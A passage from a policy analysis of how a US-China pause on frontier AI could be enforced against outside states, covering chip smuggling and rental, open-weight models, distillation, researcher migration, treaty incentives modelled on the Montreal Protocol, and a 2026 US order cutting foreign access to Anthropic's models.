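| 16 times | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Progress would probably slow if the leaders stopped their research. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured improvement came from a few methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. In its experiments, the transformer, the design used in today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The compute used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year, so developers got more out of the same methods each time they scaled up. An outsider with a fixed number of chips would benefit much less.

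The experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, so applying their results to frontier models is a large extrapolation. Epoch AI also thinks that better training data explains a good part of the progress, and outsiders could keep improving their data without larger runs. But researchers at the University of Chicago's XLab, writing for Epoch AI, found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and test. That would also slow an outsider with few chips.

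Nobody has measured how large the slowdown would be. If progress ran at half its recent pace, Epoch AI's guess of tenfold a year would become about threefold. Threefold is probably too low for recent progress but a reasonable guess for a pause. Progress could still come in sudden jumps rather than at a steady average rate. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Barnett (2026) adds in *The Closing Window* that restrictions on human researchers would matter far less if AI systems could do the research themselves.

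### Chips already abroad

The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects outsiders' stocks of useful chips to shrink as the chips break down and become obsolete. But obsolescence would matter less under a freeze than it does in a race, because an outsider trying to match a frozen frontier would not have to keep up with new chips. In a race, an old cluster soon looks small beside the newest ones. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

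Chips also break down more slowly than methods improve. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the run 220 times in 54 days. Even if every fault had destroyed a chip, the cluster would have lost only about 9 per cent of its chips in a year. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, the remaining 91 per cent could do 2.7 times as much as the full cluster could a year earlier. Two-thirds of the chips would have to fail every year to cancel the gain.

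Mistral's Bruno cluster could perform about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days if Mistral gave all of it to one training run. If methods outside the agreement also kept making training about 2.7 times more efficient each year, the cluster could match a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the largest of 2025, after some 17 months without new chips. Matching 3 × 10^27 FLOP, the upper limit for an OpenAI run that year, would take a little over three years.

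Export denial would hold back Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and South Korea much more, because most of the chips they have announced were not yet running in July. But it would have to begin before the chips arrived. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips first, so long public negotiations could weaken the controls before they began.

### Smuggling

The best evidence on smuggling comes from American controls on chip exports to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute there. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

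Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It first added up the chips covered by indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations, chips that never reached China and undetected cases. Its central assumption was that investigators and reporters find about a quarter of all smuggling. It then estimated how many sellers operate in China's grey market and how much each sold. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000. An earlier estimate by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk was lower, at 452,000, but well within the same range.

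A country trying to catch up would need far fewer chips than Epoch AI thinks reached China. A training run of 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP takes about 100,000 H100s for 100 days, or 15 per cent of that total.

Investigators often learn of shipments months or years later. According to *5G CATS* (2026), on 1 October police arrested the owner of a Californian server company for allegedly using false paperwork to send $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that such cases are hard to prevent because export controls depend on governments being able to check who uses a chip after its sale and notice when it passes through a third country, but provide no means of doing either.

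The MIRI draft's registers and inspections would supply some of those means inside party states. Smuggling 10,000 chips out of a monitored data centre would be harder than ordering them for a fictitious customer in Malaysia. But the registers would not cover chips sold to third countries before the agreement.

### Rented computing power

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* roughly estimates that 9 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would monitor rented chips in party states like any others, so a French company could not use them for a banned run. Rented chips in non-party states would escape these checks.

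The United States tried to close a similar gap for China on 19 November 2026. The export-control agency BIS (2026) said its new rule should stop companies from getting round chip controls by using data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides significant compute to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American buyers.

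Compute counts as significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 has 15,824 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s at one data centre or a group of linked ones. At 40 per cent utilisation, these chips could perform 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, more than twice the limit in the MIRI draft. A threshold meant to slow Chinese frontier developers would therefore be too high to enforce that limit.

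The remote-access rule also restricts customers solely by the location of their headquarters, so a French, Korean or Emirati company can still rent as many chips as it can afford. A US-China agreement could use the same method, but it would need to take China off the restricted list and add the non-parties.

### New factories outside the agreement

The MIRI team argues that an outside country would find it "virtually impossible" to make state-of-the-art AI hardware if a coalition included China, the United States and their close allies. Barnett thinks governments could track new production much more easily than find old chips, since new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

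However, an outsider could match a frozen frontier with less advanced chips if it had enough of them. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to China, but Huawei's expected output for 2026 is still equivalent to between 155,000 and 400,000 H100s, if one B300 equals 2.5 H100s. That is at most about 2 per cent of the American total, but even 155,000 would be enough for the run of 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues from China's experience that denial backfires. It says the controls caused Chinese companies to adapt in ways that may speed up competition, and cites a study that found no evidence of harm to innovation at thirty semiconductor companies. But after four years of broad controls, Huawei's output is still tiny by American standards, so the companies' innovation has not yet made up for the lost supply.

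Few outsiders could repeat even that effort. China had a huge domestic market, generous state funding and many of ASML's older machines. Saudi Arabia, by comparison, has money but no advanced chip industry. But Europe, South Korea and Japan together have ASML, Samsung, SK Hynix and Tokyo Electron. If Washington and Beijing tried to cut them off, they could probably build a supply chain with much less American technology, though it would take years, partly because ASML builds the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego. Denial is therefore most likely to backfire against the countries whose help the parties need.

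### What China's help would change

China's participation would remove the main known destination for smuggled chips and deny other outsiders access to the largest chip industry outside American influence. Selling smuggled chips is currently legal in China, according to Epoch AI. If Beijing banned the trade and shared its customs records, investigators could find suspicious shipments much sooner. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. A mismatch that large would give two cooperating governments an obvious lead.

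China would want something in return for helping to enforce the controls. The MIRI draft would give it easier access to Nvidia's chips for permitted uses, but the United States could still veto sales of EUV machines to it. China would be helping to deny other countries equipment that it could not buy itself. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will reject any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten China's trade to get a mutual deal. A government that joined under such a threat might not try very hard to catch smugglers.

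For a pause of a few years, the benefits of Chinese enforcement seem to outweigh the risk that outsiders will build their own chips, because smuggling can begin at once, while a new supply chain takes longer to build. Over the fourteen years of Plan A's slowdown, outsiders would have time to build factories. Better methods would be an even larger problem. If they cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, the requirement would fall almost five-million-fold over the slowdown, and even a rate of 1.5 would reduce it nearly 300-fold. A pause that long could not rely on chip controls unless the spread of new methods also slowed.

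## Can models, know-how and researchers be kept from moving abroad?

Governments cannot take back models that companies have already released, because anyone who has downloaded one can keep it and copy it. They have a better chance of containing unreleased models and methods that only a few companies know. They have less control over researchers, many of whom are citizens of third countries and could go home. These leaks matter more the longer a pause lasts, because an outsider with better methods needs fewer chips.

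### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long ago a publicly available proprietary model had first matched each open one. On 3 December the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at the level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

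Other measures give a somewhat longer gap. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average of about four months, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the delay in cybersecurity at six to seven. Developers also have stronger unreleased models, and open models lost ground when Artificial Analysis added private questions to its tests. Even so, open models trail the frontier by less than most third countries' own developers do. Mistral may be a year behind the frontier in coding and further behind overall, but any French company with enough chips can run Kimi today.

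It can also train the model further at little cost. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, a short piece of text. Amazon Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only about 55 billion of them at a time, so training it on another 10 billion tokens would take

6 × 5.5 × 10^10 × 10^10 ≈ 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP

This amount of training is a third of the level at which monitoring would begin under the MIRI draft, and Mistral's Bruno cluster could do it in about four minutes. It can make a model better at particular work, but would probably not take the model past the frontier by itself.

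No government could recall these models. At one byte per parameter, Ergo is a file of about 1.1 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. People also build on the models they download. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The parties could order the website to delete them, but copies on private computers in other countries would remain.

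Every outsider therefore has access to at least the best model that anyone has released by the day an agreement starts. On Raschka's figures, that model would now be about three months behind the public frontier. If the gap stayed the same and the parties took another year to sign, outsiders would have a model that was better by a year's progress. Scher and colleagues want to stop early partly because once a model is dangerous merely to run, governments have to control its use as well as its training.

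Outsiders could still gain capability after a freeze if companies in the party states were free to publish models they had already trained. Plan A would ban new advanced open-weight models. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that under the ban people could run advanced AI only on computers open to government monitoring. A co-author of Plan A replied that it "would still work OK" without the ban. That may be true inside the party states, but without the ban outsiders could download the most advanced models from before the freeze instead of spending months or years catching up.

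### Distillation and theft

A follower that cannot download a model can still distil one that is for sale by training its own model on the answers it gets. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 compared two 32-billion-parameter models, one trained on R1's outputs and the other by trial and error alone. On a hard mathematics test, the distilled model scored 72.6 per cent and the other 47 per cent.

Distillation still requires a good model to start from. Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style but little of its factual accuracy, and that a better base model helped more than more imitation data. Nobody outside the companies trying to catch up with the frontier knows how many months distillation has saved them, but some evidently think it is worthwhile. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000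 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

During a freeze, outsiders could keep distilling the frozen models as long as the parties' companies sold access to them. That could bring outsiders close to the frontier, though hardly beyond it. The MIRI draft mentions a ban on such access as a possible further step, and the United States has already shown that it can impose one. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the June order to Anthropic required a licence before any foreign person, including an Anthropic employee, could use its Mythos and Fable models. But the order also made foreign customers want models that nobody could cut off, so a permanent ban, though meant to slow outside competitors, might create new ones.

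Theft would give an outsider the model itself. Meta's first Llama model leaked within about a week of its limited release to researchers in 2023, and an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a Mistral model a year later. Neither leak required a foreign intelligence service. In a 2024 study of 38 ways to steal model weights, RAND concluded that protection against the most capable states was not yet possible. A freeze would give companies time to improve their security, but it would also raise the value of a theft, since no newer model would make the stolen one obsolete.

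### Banned research and rules that follow people

Downloading a model does not teach someone how to build the next one. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its training data. Methods spread through papers, teaching, joint projects and staff who change jobs. Articles VIII and IX of the MIRI draft are meant to close these routes.

Article VIII restricts research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, training spread over unmonitored sites, and better ways of designing and making AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. An international body would divide the restricted work into controlled research, which governments would have to monitor, and prohibited research, which they would have to stop.

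The no-assistance rule in Article VIII is much broader than its counterpart in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Parties may not help prohibited research by "funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing", providing controlled tools or chips, or arranging collaboration. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. If all three countries were parties, all three governments would be responsible for stopping the work. The MIRI Technical Governance Team adds that the duty should apply to people and firms wherever they go, so that researchers who moved to a non-party state to continue banned work would risk arrest.

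Under Article IX, each party would have an agency that knew the researchers working close to the banned areas of research, punished violations and received reports of accidental discoveries. The United States and China would interview researchers, with the home government allowed to observe, and could place auditors inside high-risk organisations. An international body would also track where people with restricted knowledge worked. A non-party state would not have to admit the interviewers or auditors.

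The United States tried a rule of this kind in October 2022, when it barred its citizens and permanent residents, wherever they lived, from helping advanced chip factories in China without a licence. ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China, and some Americans left Chinese chip companies. But the rule worked only on people who valued their ties to the United States more than their jobs. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese equipment maker AMEC, kept his job and gave up his American citizenship.

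An AI rule would have a larger gap, because a duty based on American citizenship would not apply to a French researcher who leaves a San Francisco laboratory for Paris. Export law could still forbid the researcher to take controlled information home. This would be hard to enforce, because countries usually extradite people only for acts that are crimes in both countries, and France would not have banned the research.

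### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. Their purpose differs from that of the MIRI draft, as they would limit what Chinese companies may transfer abroad rather than what they may develop. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the outright bans would cover the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, agents that serve defence and core government work, designs for some advanced AI chips, and tools that write malicious code. AI methods for finding software vulnerabilities would need a licence.

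The draft notice, China's Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. This is sensible, because nobody can recall that technology. But the ministry also told Xinhua that it would license new open-source releases automatically, almost as soon as the company files. The draft would therefore still allow the open-source releases through which third states now get most of their Chinese AI.

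| Activity | MIRI draft | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a new general training method | Prohibited, if the method is | Near-automatic licence to open-source it |
| Using work published earlier | Existing papers remain available, but parties may not build on them in prohibited research | Exempt |
| Selling access to a model online | Allowed for existing models, with a ban on non-parties as an option | Outside the controls |
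| Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's computers | No specific rule for models that already exist | Needs a licence |
| Joint research with foreign partners | Prohibited, if the research is | Automatic licence |

China would also give extra help to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body it proposed in 2025, when they need technology for training or joint work. That promise could conflict with a no-assistance rule under a US-China pause.

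Most of the draft could still change, since the public consultation closed only on 15 November, but the registration requirement took effect on the day of the announcement. Exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies, including any that were already under way. The requirement covers selling or licensing the technology abroad, as well as a foreign owner taking control of the company that holds it. Within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing, according to a state-affiliated account cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

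Beijing may still become stricter. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that officials had talked to companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The draft controls at least give China a list, a registration system and officials who know how to use them, and a restraint agreement could build on all three.

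### Where researchers work and how readily they move

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They began by counting the people credited on six major models, which gave 2,708 names. About 80 per cent of these worked on American models and the rest on Chinese ones, although some of Google's staff are in London. The group that matters most may be far smaller. David Luan, who then led an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model.

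Academic talent is more widely spread. The think tank MacroPolo studied authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Of the top 2 per cent, 57 per cent worked in the United States and 12 per cent in China, so roughly three in ten worked somewhere else. Countries such as Britain and France therefore already have capable researchers. Their main shortage is of people who have run very large training projects.

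Researchers who have settled in a leading country usually stay. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment followed up 100 leading Chinese researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019, and found that 87 still did. Those six years included a pandemic and growing official suspicion of Chinese scientists, but American laboratories offered the best pay, the most chips and the most interesting work throughout. A pause would take away the most interesting work, so a larger share would probably leave.

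Small companies can move abroad quickly. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in mid-2025. It took about 40 core technical staff and dismissed most of its other staff in China. When Meta agreed to buy the company that December, China's commerce ministry began examining whether the deal broke its rules on technology exports.

A frontier laboratory would find it much harder to move than Manus did. Manus built its product on other companies' models, so it had no huge computing fleet to replace. OpenAI had about 50 times as much computing power at the end of 2025 as Mistral's Bruno cluster has. A frontier laboratory would also need a government willing to admit its staff, investors willing to defy Washington, and a way to take its weights and code abroad without breaking export law. The more likely danger is that a few dozen experienced people would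 leave and join a developer that already had chips.

### Paying weapons scientists to stay

Governments faced a similar problem when the Soviet Union collapsed. Thousands of weapons scientists were paid very little, often months late. In 1992 Russian security officers stopped dozens of missile specialists at a Moscow airport on their way to North Korea. A travel ban could stop such a group from leaving, but it did not address their low pay.

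The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994. A sister centre in Kyiv followed. Scientists proposed civilian projects, and the Moscow centre paid them directly while they stayed at their own institutes. By its own count, it supported more than 70,000 people over the next two decades with roughly $800 million in project money, or about $11,000 a person, mostly for part-time work.

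Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. In their results, published in 2005, about a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran. Scientists with Western grants were significantly less likely to say so. This is encouraging evidence that the grants helped, but the survey measured only intentions, and the scientists who won grants may have had better prospects at home anyway.

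American auditors were more critical of a related programme at the US Department of Energy. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office checked 97 of its projects and found that more than half of the roughly 6,450 scientists it paid through them had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. Some institutes also used the money to recruit young staff, so the programme was helping to keep weapons institutes open, contrary to its purpose. Russia left the Moscow centre in 2015, and the centre moved its headquarters to Kazakhstan.

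The MIRI team wants funded places in safer research for former AI developers, partly to make them more expensive for outsiders to hire. Paying all 5,000 people $1 million a year would cost $5 billion, a tenth of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. That should be enough to keep most of them, but it would not keep the 150 or so whom outsiders would want most. Companies have reportedly offered a few researchers packages of $100 million, and at that price a rich state could hire all 150 for $15 billion. Many of the 150 are already wealthy and might leave to keep working at the frontier, which they could not do in a job funded for other research.

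### Academic freedom, enforcement and early departures

A ban on teaching and publishing would greatly affect universities. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They argue, however, that the ban would cover only general AI capability and that scientists have accepted limits before, as when biologists at Asilomar agreed in 1975 not to do certain genetic experiments. But the biologists wrote those rules themselves, whereas under the MIRI design officials could change the limits on AI research immediately in an emergency, for 30 days unless the Executive Council objected. A professor might therefore not know whether next month's lecture would be legal. American courts have also never settled whether the government may ban the publication of privately discovered nuclear secrets, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided this.

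Research bans are hardest to enforce against small projects. Scher and colleagues concede that a new approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers. They reply that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, and that intelligence agencies would notice a large project. They also cite American export controls on encryption as a precedent, but those controls did not stop the encryption program PGP from spreading abroad soon after its release in 1991. Its supporters later exported the code legally as a printed book, which volunteers in Europe scanned back into computers. A published AI method would spread just as easily, but testing it at the frontier would still take thousands of chips. Research bans are therefore most likely to work where chip controls already work.

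Researchers might also leave before the rules take effect. When Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities after a federal campaign against economic espionage, 61 per cent said they had thought about leaving the country. A public negotiation over travel bans and interviews could have the same effect on AI researchers. A government could partly address this by announcing a registration duty and applying it the same day, as China did. That would catch a company selling its technology, but not an engineer who resigned and moved abroad. Retention pay could start during the talks and would not give researchers a reason to leave sooner.

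## What would bring other states into an AI agreement?

Controls on chips, models and researchers work better with the help of states that might prefer to stay outside. Since the early 1990s, economists have studied why governments join treaties, mostly environmental ones. Their models suggest that an agreement without rewards or penalties will attract few members, especially when a lot is at stake. Trade penalties and money for poorer members can make an agreement universal, as they did for the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. An AI agreement could copy some of the protocol's methods, but states that joined would have to give up something that has no close substitute.

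### Why agreements stay small

No court can force a country to stay in a treaty. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Scott Barrett therefore looked for agreements that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. A simple version of the model has ten identical countries. Each country that holds back loses 10 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of b. If k countries hold back, each of them gets kb − 10, while each outsider gets kb.

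Outsiders always do better than members, so a member stays only if its departure would make the others give up, which happens when kb falls below 10. The agreement therefore settles at the smallest number of members, k, for which kb is more than 10.

| Benefit b | Members | Gain per member | Gain per outsider | Gain per country if all ten joined | Share of the possible total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
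| 1.2 | 9 | 0.8 | 10.8 | 2 | 90% |
| 2.2 | 5 | 1 | 11 | 12 | 50% |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 30 | 30% |

The agreement is smallest in the last row, where cooperation is worth most. A fourth country would get 6 by joining but 12 by staying out.

In this model, an agreement between only two countries is stable when b is between 5 and 10, because restraint is then worthwhile for two countries acting together but not for one acting alone. If the United States and China valued restraint that highly, they would go ahead without other states, which would have little reason to join.

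The model assumes that benefits add up, so an outsider only fails to contribute. But an outsider that reached the AI frontier could cancel the benefit altogether. The parties would then offer more to bring it in, and it could demand more. The model also assumes that everyone agrees on b. A government that does not believe advanced AI is dangerous will see only the burden of joining, however many others have joined.

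### How trade penalties can tip outsiders into joining

Now suppose members refuse to trade with outsiders, and both countries lose 2 for each broken trade link. In the middle row of the table, b is 2.2. With six members, an outsider gets 1.2 by staying out and would get −0.6 by joining. With seven members, it gets 1.4 outside and 3.6 inside, so it joins. The last two countries then have even more reason to join, and each of the ten ends up with 12.

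Reaching seven members is difficult. With only five, each would lose 9 by keeping up the ban, so outsiders would not believe the threat. A treaty can avoid this problem by taking effect only once enough countries have ratified it. Large members also help, since an outsider cares about how much trade it would lose rather than how many countries have joined. The United States and China produce more than 40 per cent of the world's output, so they might be enough to persuade many smaller economies to join.

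William Nordhaus tested a milder penalty in *Climate Clubs* (2015), using a 15-region model of the world. Club members would adopt a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, unlike the EU's border charge, which covers only the carbon in certain goods. No club survived without a tariff. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, a 5 per cent tariff was enough to bring in every region. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff, the highest Nordhaus tried, could not bring them all in. A club that demands more of its members therefore needs a larger penalty for staying out.

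The EU sold about €745 billion of goods to the United States and China in 2024. A 5 per cent tariff on the same volume would cost about €37 billion a year, or about 0.2 per cent of the EU's output. That is more than Mistral is worth, so a French government that thought only about money would probably join. But Nordhaus left out retaliation, and the EU has had a legal instrument for responding to economic coercion since 2023. European governments might also doubt that joining would spare them from tariffs, because in 2025 the United States put tariffs of about 15 per cent on most goods from the EU, Japan and South Korea for reasons unrelated to AI.

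### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, especially the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. It could take effect only once at least 11 parties, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, had ratified it, so no early member had to act almost alone.

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-parties. From 1990, parties could not import the chemicals it controlled from non-parties, and a later amendment also banned exports to them. The parties then extended the import ban to products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. They considered including goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards, but decided this was not feasible. A non-party was exempt from the restrictions if the parties found that it was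 complying with the Protocol's limits.

South Korea, which exported many of the affected goods, joined in 1992, and historians generally count the trade rules among its main reasons for joining. Taiwan could not join as a state but applied the limits anyway. Parties rarely had to enforce the ban against a determined holdout, because so many countries joined.

The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries easier terms. Under Article 5, a developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of ozone-depleting chemicals per person each year could delay its cuts for ten years. China and India still refused to join without financial help. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. They gave it $160 million for its first three years and promised another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.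 Developed and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund, so the donors could not change the terms on their own. In 2009 the protocol became one of the first two treaties that every member of the United Nations had ratified, and its parties have phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals it controls.

Substitutes did most to make this possible. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, said in 1986 that it could have alternatives ready in about five years if regulation made them worth developing. The ban then gave DuPont a market for them. The United States, as the leading power, also had an unusually strong reason to act. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the country $21 billion and bring it more than $1.3 trillion in benefits, mainly from fewer skin cancer deaths, even if no other country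 took part. In Barrett's terms, the United States' own benefit, b, was larger than its cost.

### How much of this an AI agreement could copy

Existing models and specialised systems, such as those for drug discovery, are the nearest substitutes for more capable general AI. They would satisfy many businesses, but not a government that wanted a stronger model than its rivals had. This obstacle did not arise with CFCs, because no government wanted them for power over other countries.

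A rule for entry into force would also need a measure other than share of AI compute. Five American companies own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, so the United States could meet a two-thirds threshold without China or any other state. Requiring the main chip-supplying states to ratify would be more useful, but each of them could then hold up the treaty.

The AI equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's ten-year grace period for developing countries would be letting countries that are behind train models up to the level at which the leaders had stopped. Developing countries used few CFCs in the 1980s, so delaying their phase-out did limited harm. Ten more countries with experience of frontier training would be a much larger risk if the agreement later collapsed. Access to the leaders' existing models could give those countries much of the same economic benefit without that experience.

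### What the parties could offer

The main reward for members in the MIRI Technical Governance Team's draft is access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial uses, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises help with peaceful nuclear energy. The draft also proposes technical assistance and shared costs for poorer members. Monitoring would be expensive for a small economy with little intelligence capacity of its own, so the founders would pay for most of the early work.

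Rich countries could easily afford to set aside 1,000 H100s for each of 100 countries. The 100,000 chips would cost about $3.1 billion at the price Scher and colleagues use, or about 6 per cent of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. The promise to share monitoring costs is also credible, because the agreement's founders would need the monitoring for their own safety. But these offers would mean most to countries that could not build a frontier model anyway. France already has tens of thousands of advanced chips, and Saudi Arabia can pay for its own.

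Access to compute is a better reward for joining than the benefits of safe AI applications, which are harder to reserve for parties. If researchers in a party state used supervised compute to develop a cancer drug, few governments would defend keeping it from patients in a non-party state. The parties can refuse compute to non-party states without withholding such drugs.

Joining also carries a risk for states with many chips. Under the MIRI draft, a country that withdrew would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its chip clusters. The rule is meant to stop states from joining, collecting chips and then leaving. But South Korea or the Emirates might reasonably fear that joining could mean losing hardware they had already paid for.

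Plan A offers other states much more. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, says the agreement would start with the United States and China but ultimately include every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Each government would regulate its own companies, and all of them could check on one another. Frontier companies would have to publish their algorithms and provide access to their models, according to *A short summary of AI 2040*. A defender of the plan, replying to the critique *AI 2040*, expects the plan to leave more countries with frontier AI than the alternatives would.

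For a country such as France, a place near the AI frontier is a far better reward for joining than supervised compute. But countries that stay out could also read the published research, so only access to the models and chips would depend on joining.

Some states would also receive data centres. In the scenario quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040*, China builds them in Canada, and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. The hosts receive payments, jobs and a share of the new AI economy. The two powers choose these sites because each could easily seize or destroy the other's chips there if the deal collapsed. The payments would therefore have to compensate Canada and Mongolia for becoming likely targets in a crisis.

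In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the plan treats such countries as convenient geography rather than as sovereign states. He rejects its claim that worldwide participation would be "surprisingly easy" and expects Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the EU to bargain over access, exemptions and security guarantees. His argument about China applies to them too, because the concessions most likely to win them over, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington would least like to make. The plan's defenders could reply that a country that fears losing control of AI should value an American lead less, but this will persuade Washington only if its leaders share that fear.

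### What the parties could threaten

The MIRI team also proposes banning imports of AI services developed in non-party states. The threat would be credible at first, because the parties' own companies would welcome protection from foreign rivals that bore no compliance costs, and customers would lose little while the foreign models were worse. The parties would need the ban most if an outsider passed the frozen frontier, but it would then keep the world's best model from American and Chinese businesses, whose pressure for exceptions would weaken it. The parties to the Montreal Protocol faced no such pressure, because their consumers could buy CFC-free refrigerators that worked about as well.

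Denying chips would hurt a wider range of outsiders, including governments with no interest in exports. Nvidia and its suppliers would lose some foreign sales, and several other governments would have to cooperate. For states that still refuse, the MIRI team adds trade sanctions, visa bans and restrictions on raw materials. It argues that these should work because most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both. American companies also depend on other countries for Dutch machines and Korean memory.

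Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would combine the reward and the penalty by letting only countries with certified AI regulation import advanced chips. A country that failed certification could apply again after changing its rules. Belfield argues that suppliers would enforce the restriction because they would not want to equip a "compute haven", an AI version of a tax haven, that undercut their own companies and safety rules. The controls would cover fewer than one in 400,000 chips, so they would burden the parties much less than the MIRI draft's limits, which extend to phones and ordinary computers.

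The United Arab Emirates has already accepted a similar bargain. In 2023 and 2024 G42, the Emirati company now building the Abu Dhabi campus, removed Huawei equipment and sold its investments in Chinese companies to keep its access to American technology. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42. This suggests that the Gulf states will accept quite intrusive conditions in return for chips. But G42 gave up Chinese suppliers so that it could build more advanced AI. Belfield designed the agreement for states that regulate frontier training, and a certified state could continue that training. Under a pause, a country would have to stop frontier training to be certified, so the chips would be worth less to it.

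Belfield acknowledges that the scheme might look like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, unfairly dividing states that are allowed a dangerous capability from states that are not. He expects the Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent the scheme if they lose access. He also thinks China might see it as hostile, although it would give China a way to get chips that current export controls deny it. If China were a founder, that objection would mostly disappear, but smaller states would have more reason to see the scheme as a deal between powerful states.

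### The cut-off of June 2026

Promises of access to AI models are worth little if a government can cancel them at short notice. In early June 2026, Anthropic extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government made the company cut off all foreign users, as Winter-Levy and colleagues recount.

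According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, and Anthropic could comply only by switching off both Mythos 5 and the more limited Fable 5 for everyone. The order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable's safeguards, and replied that the technique had found only minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

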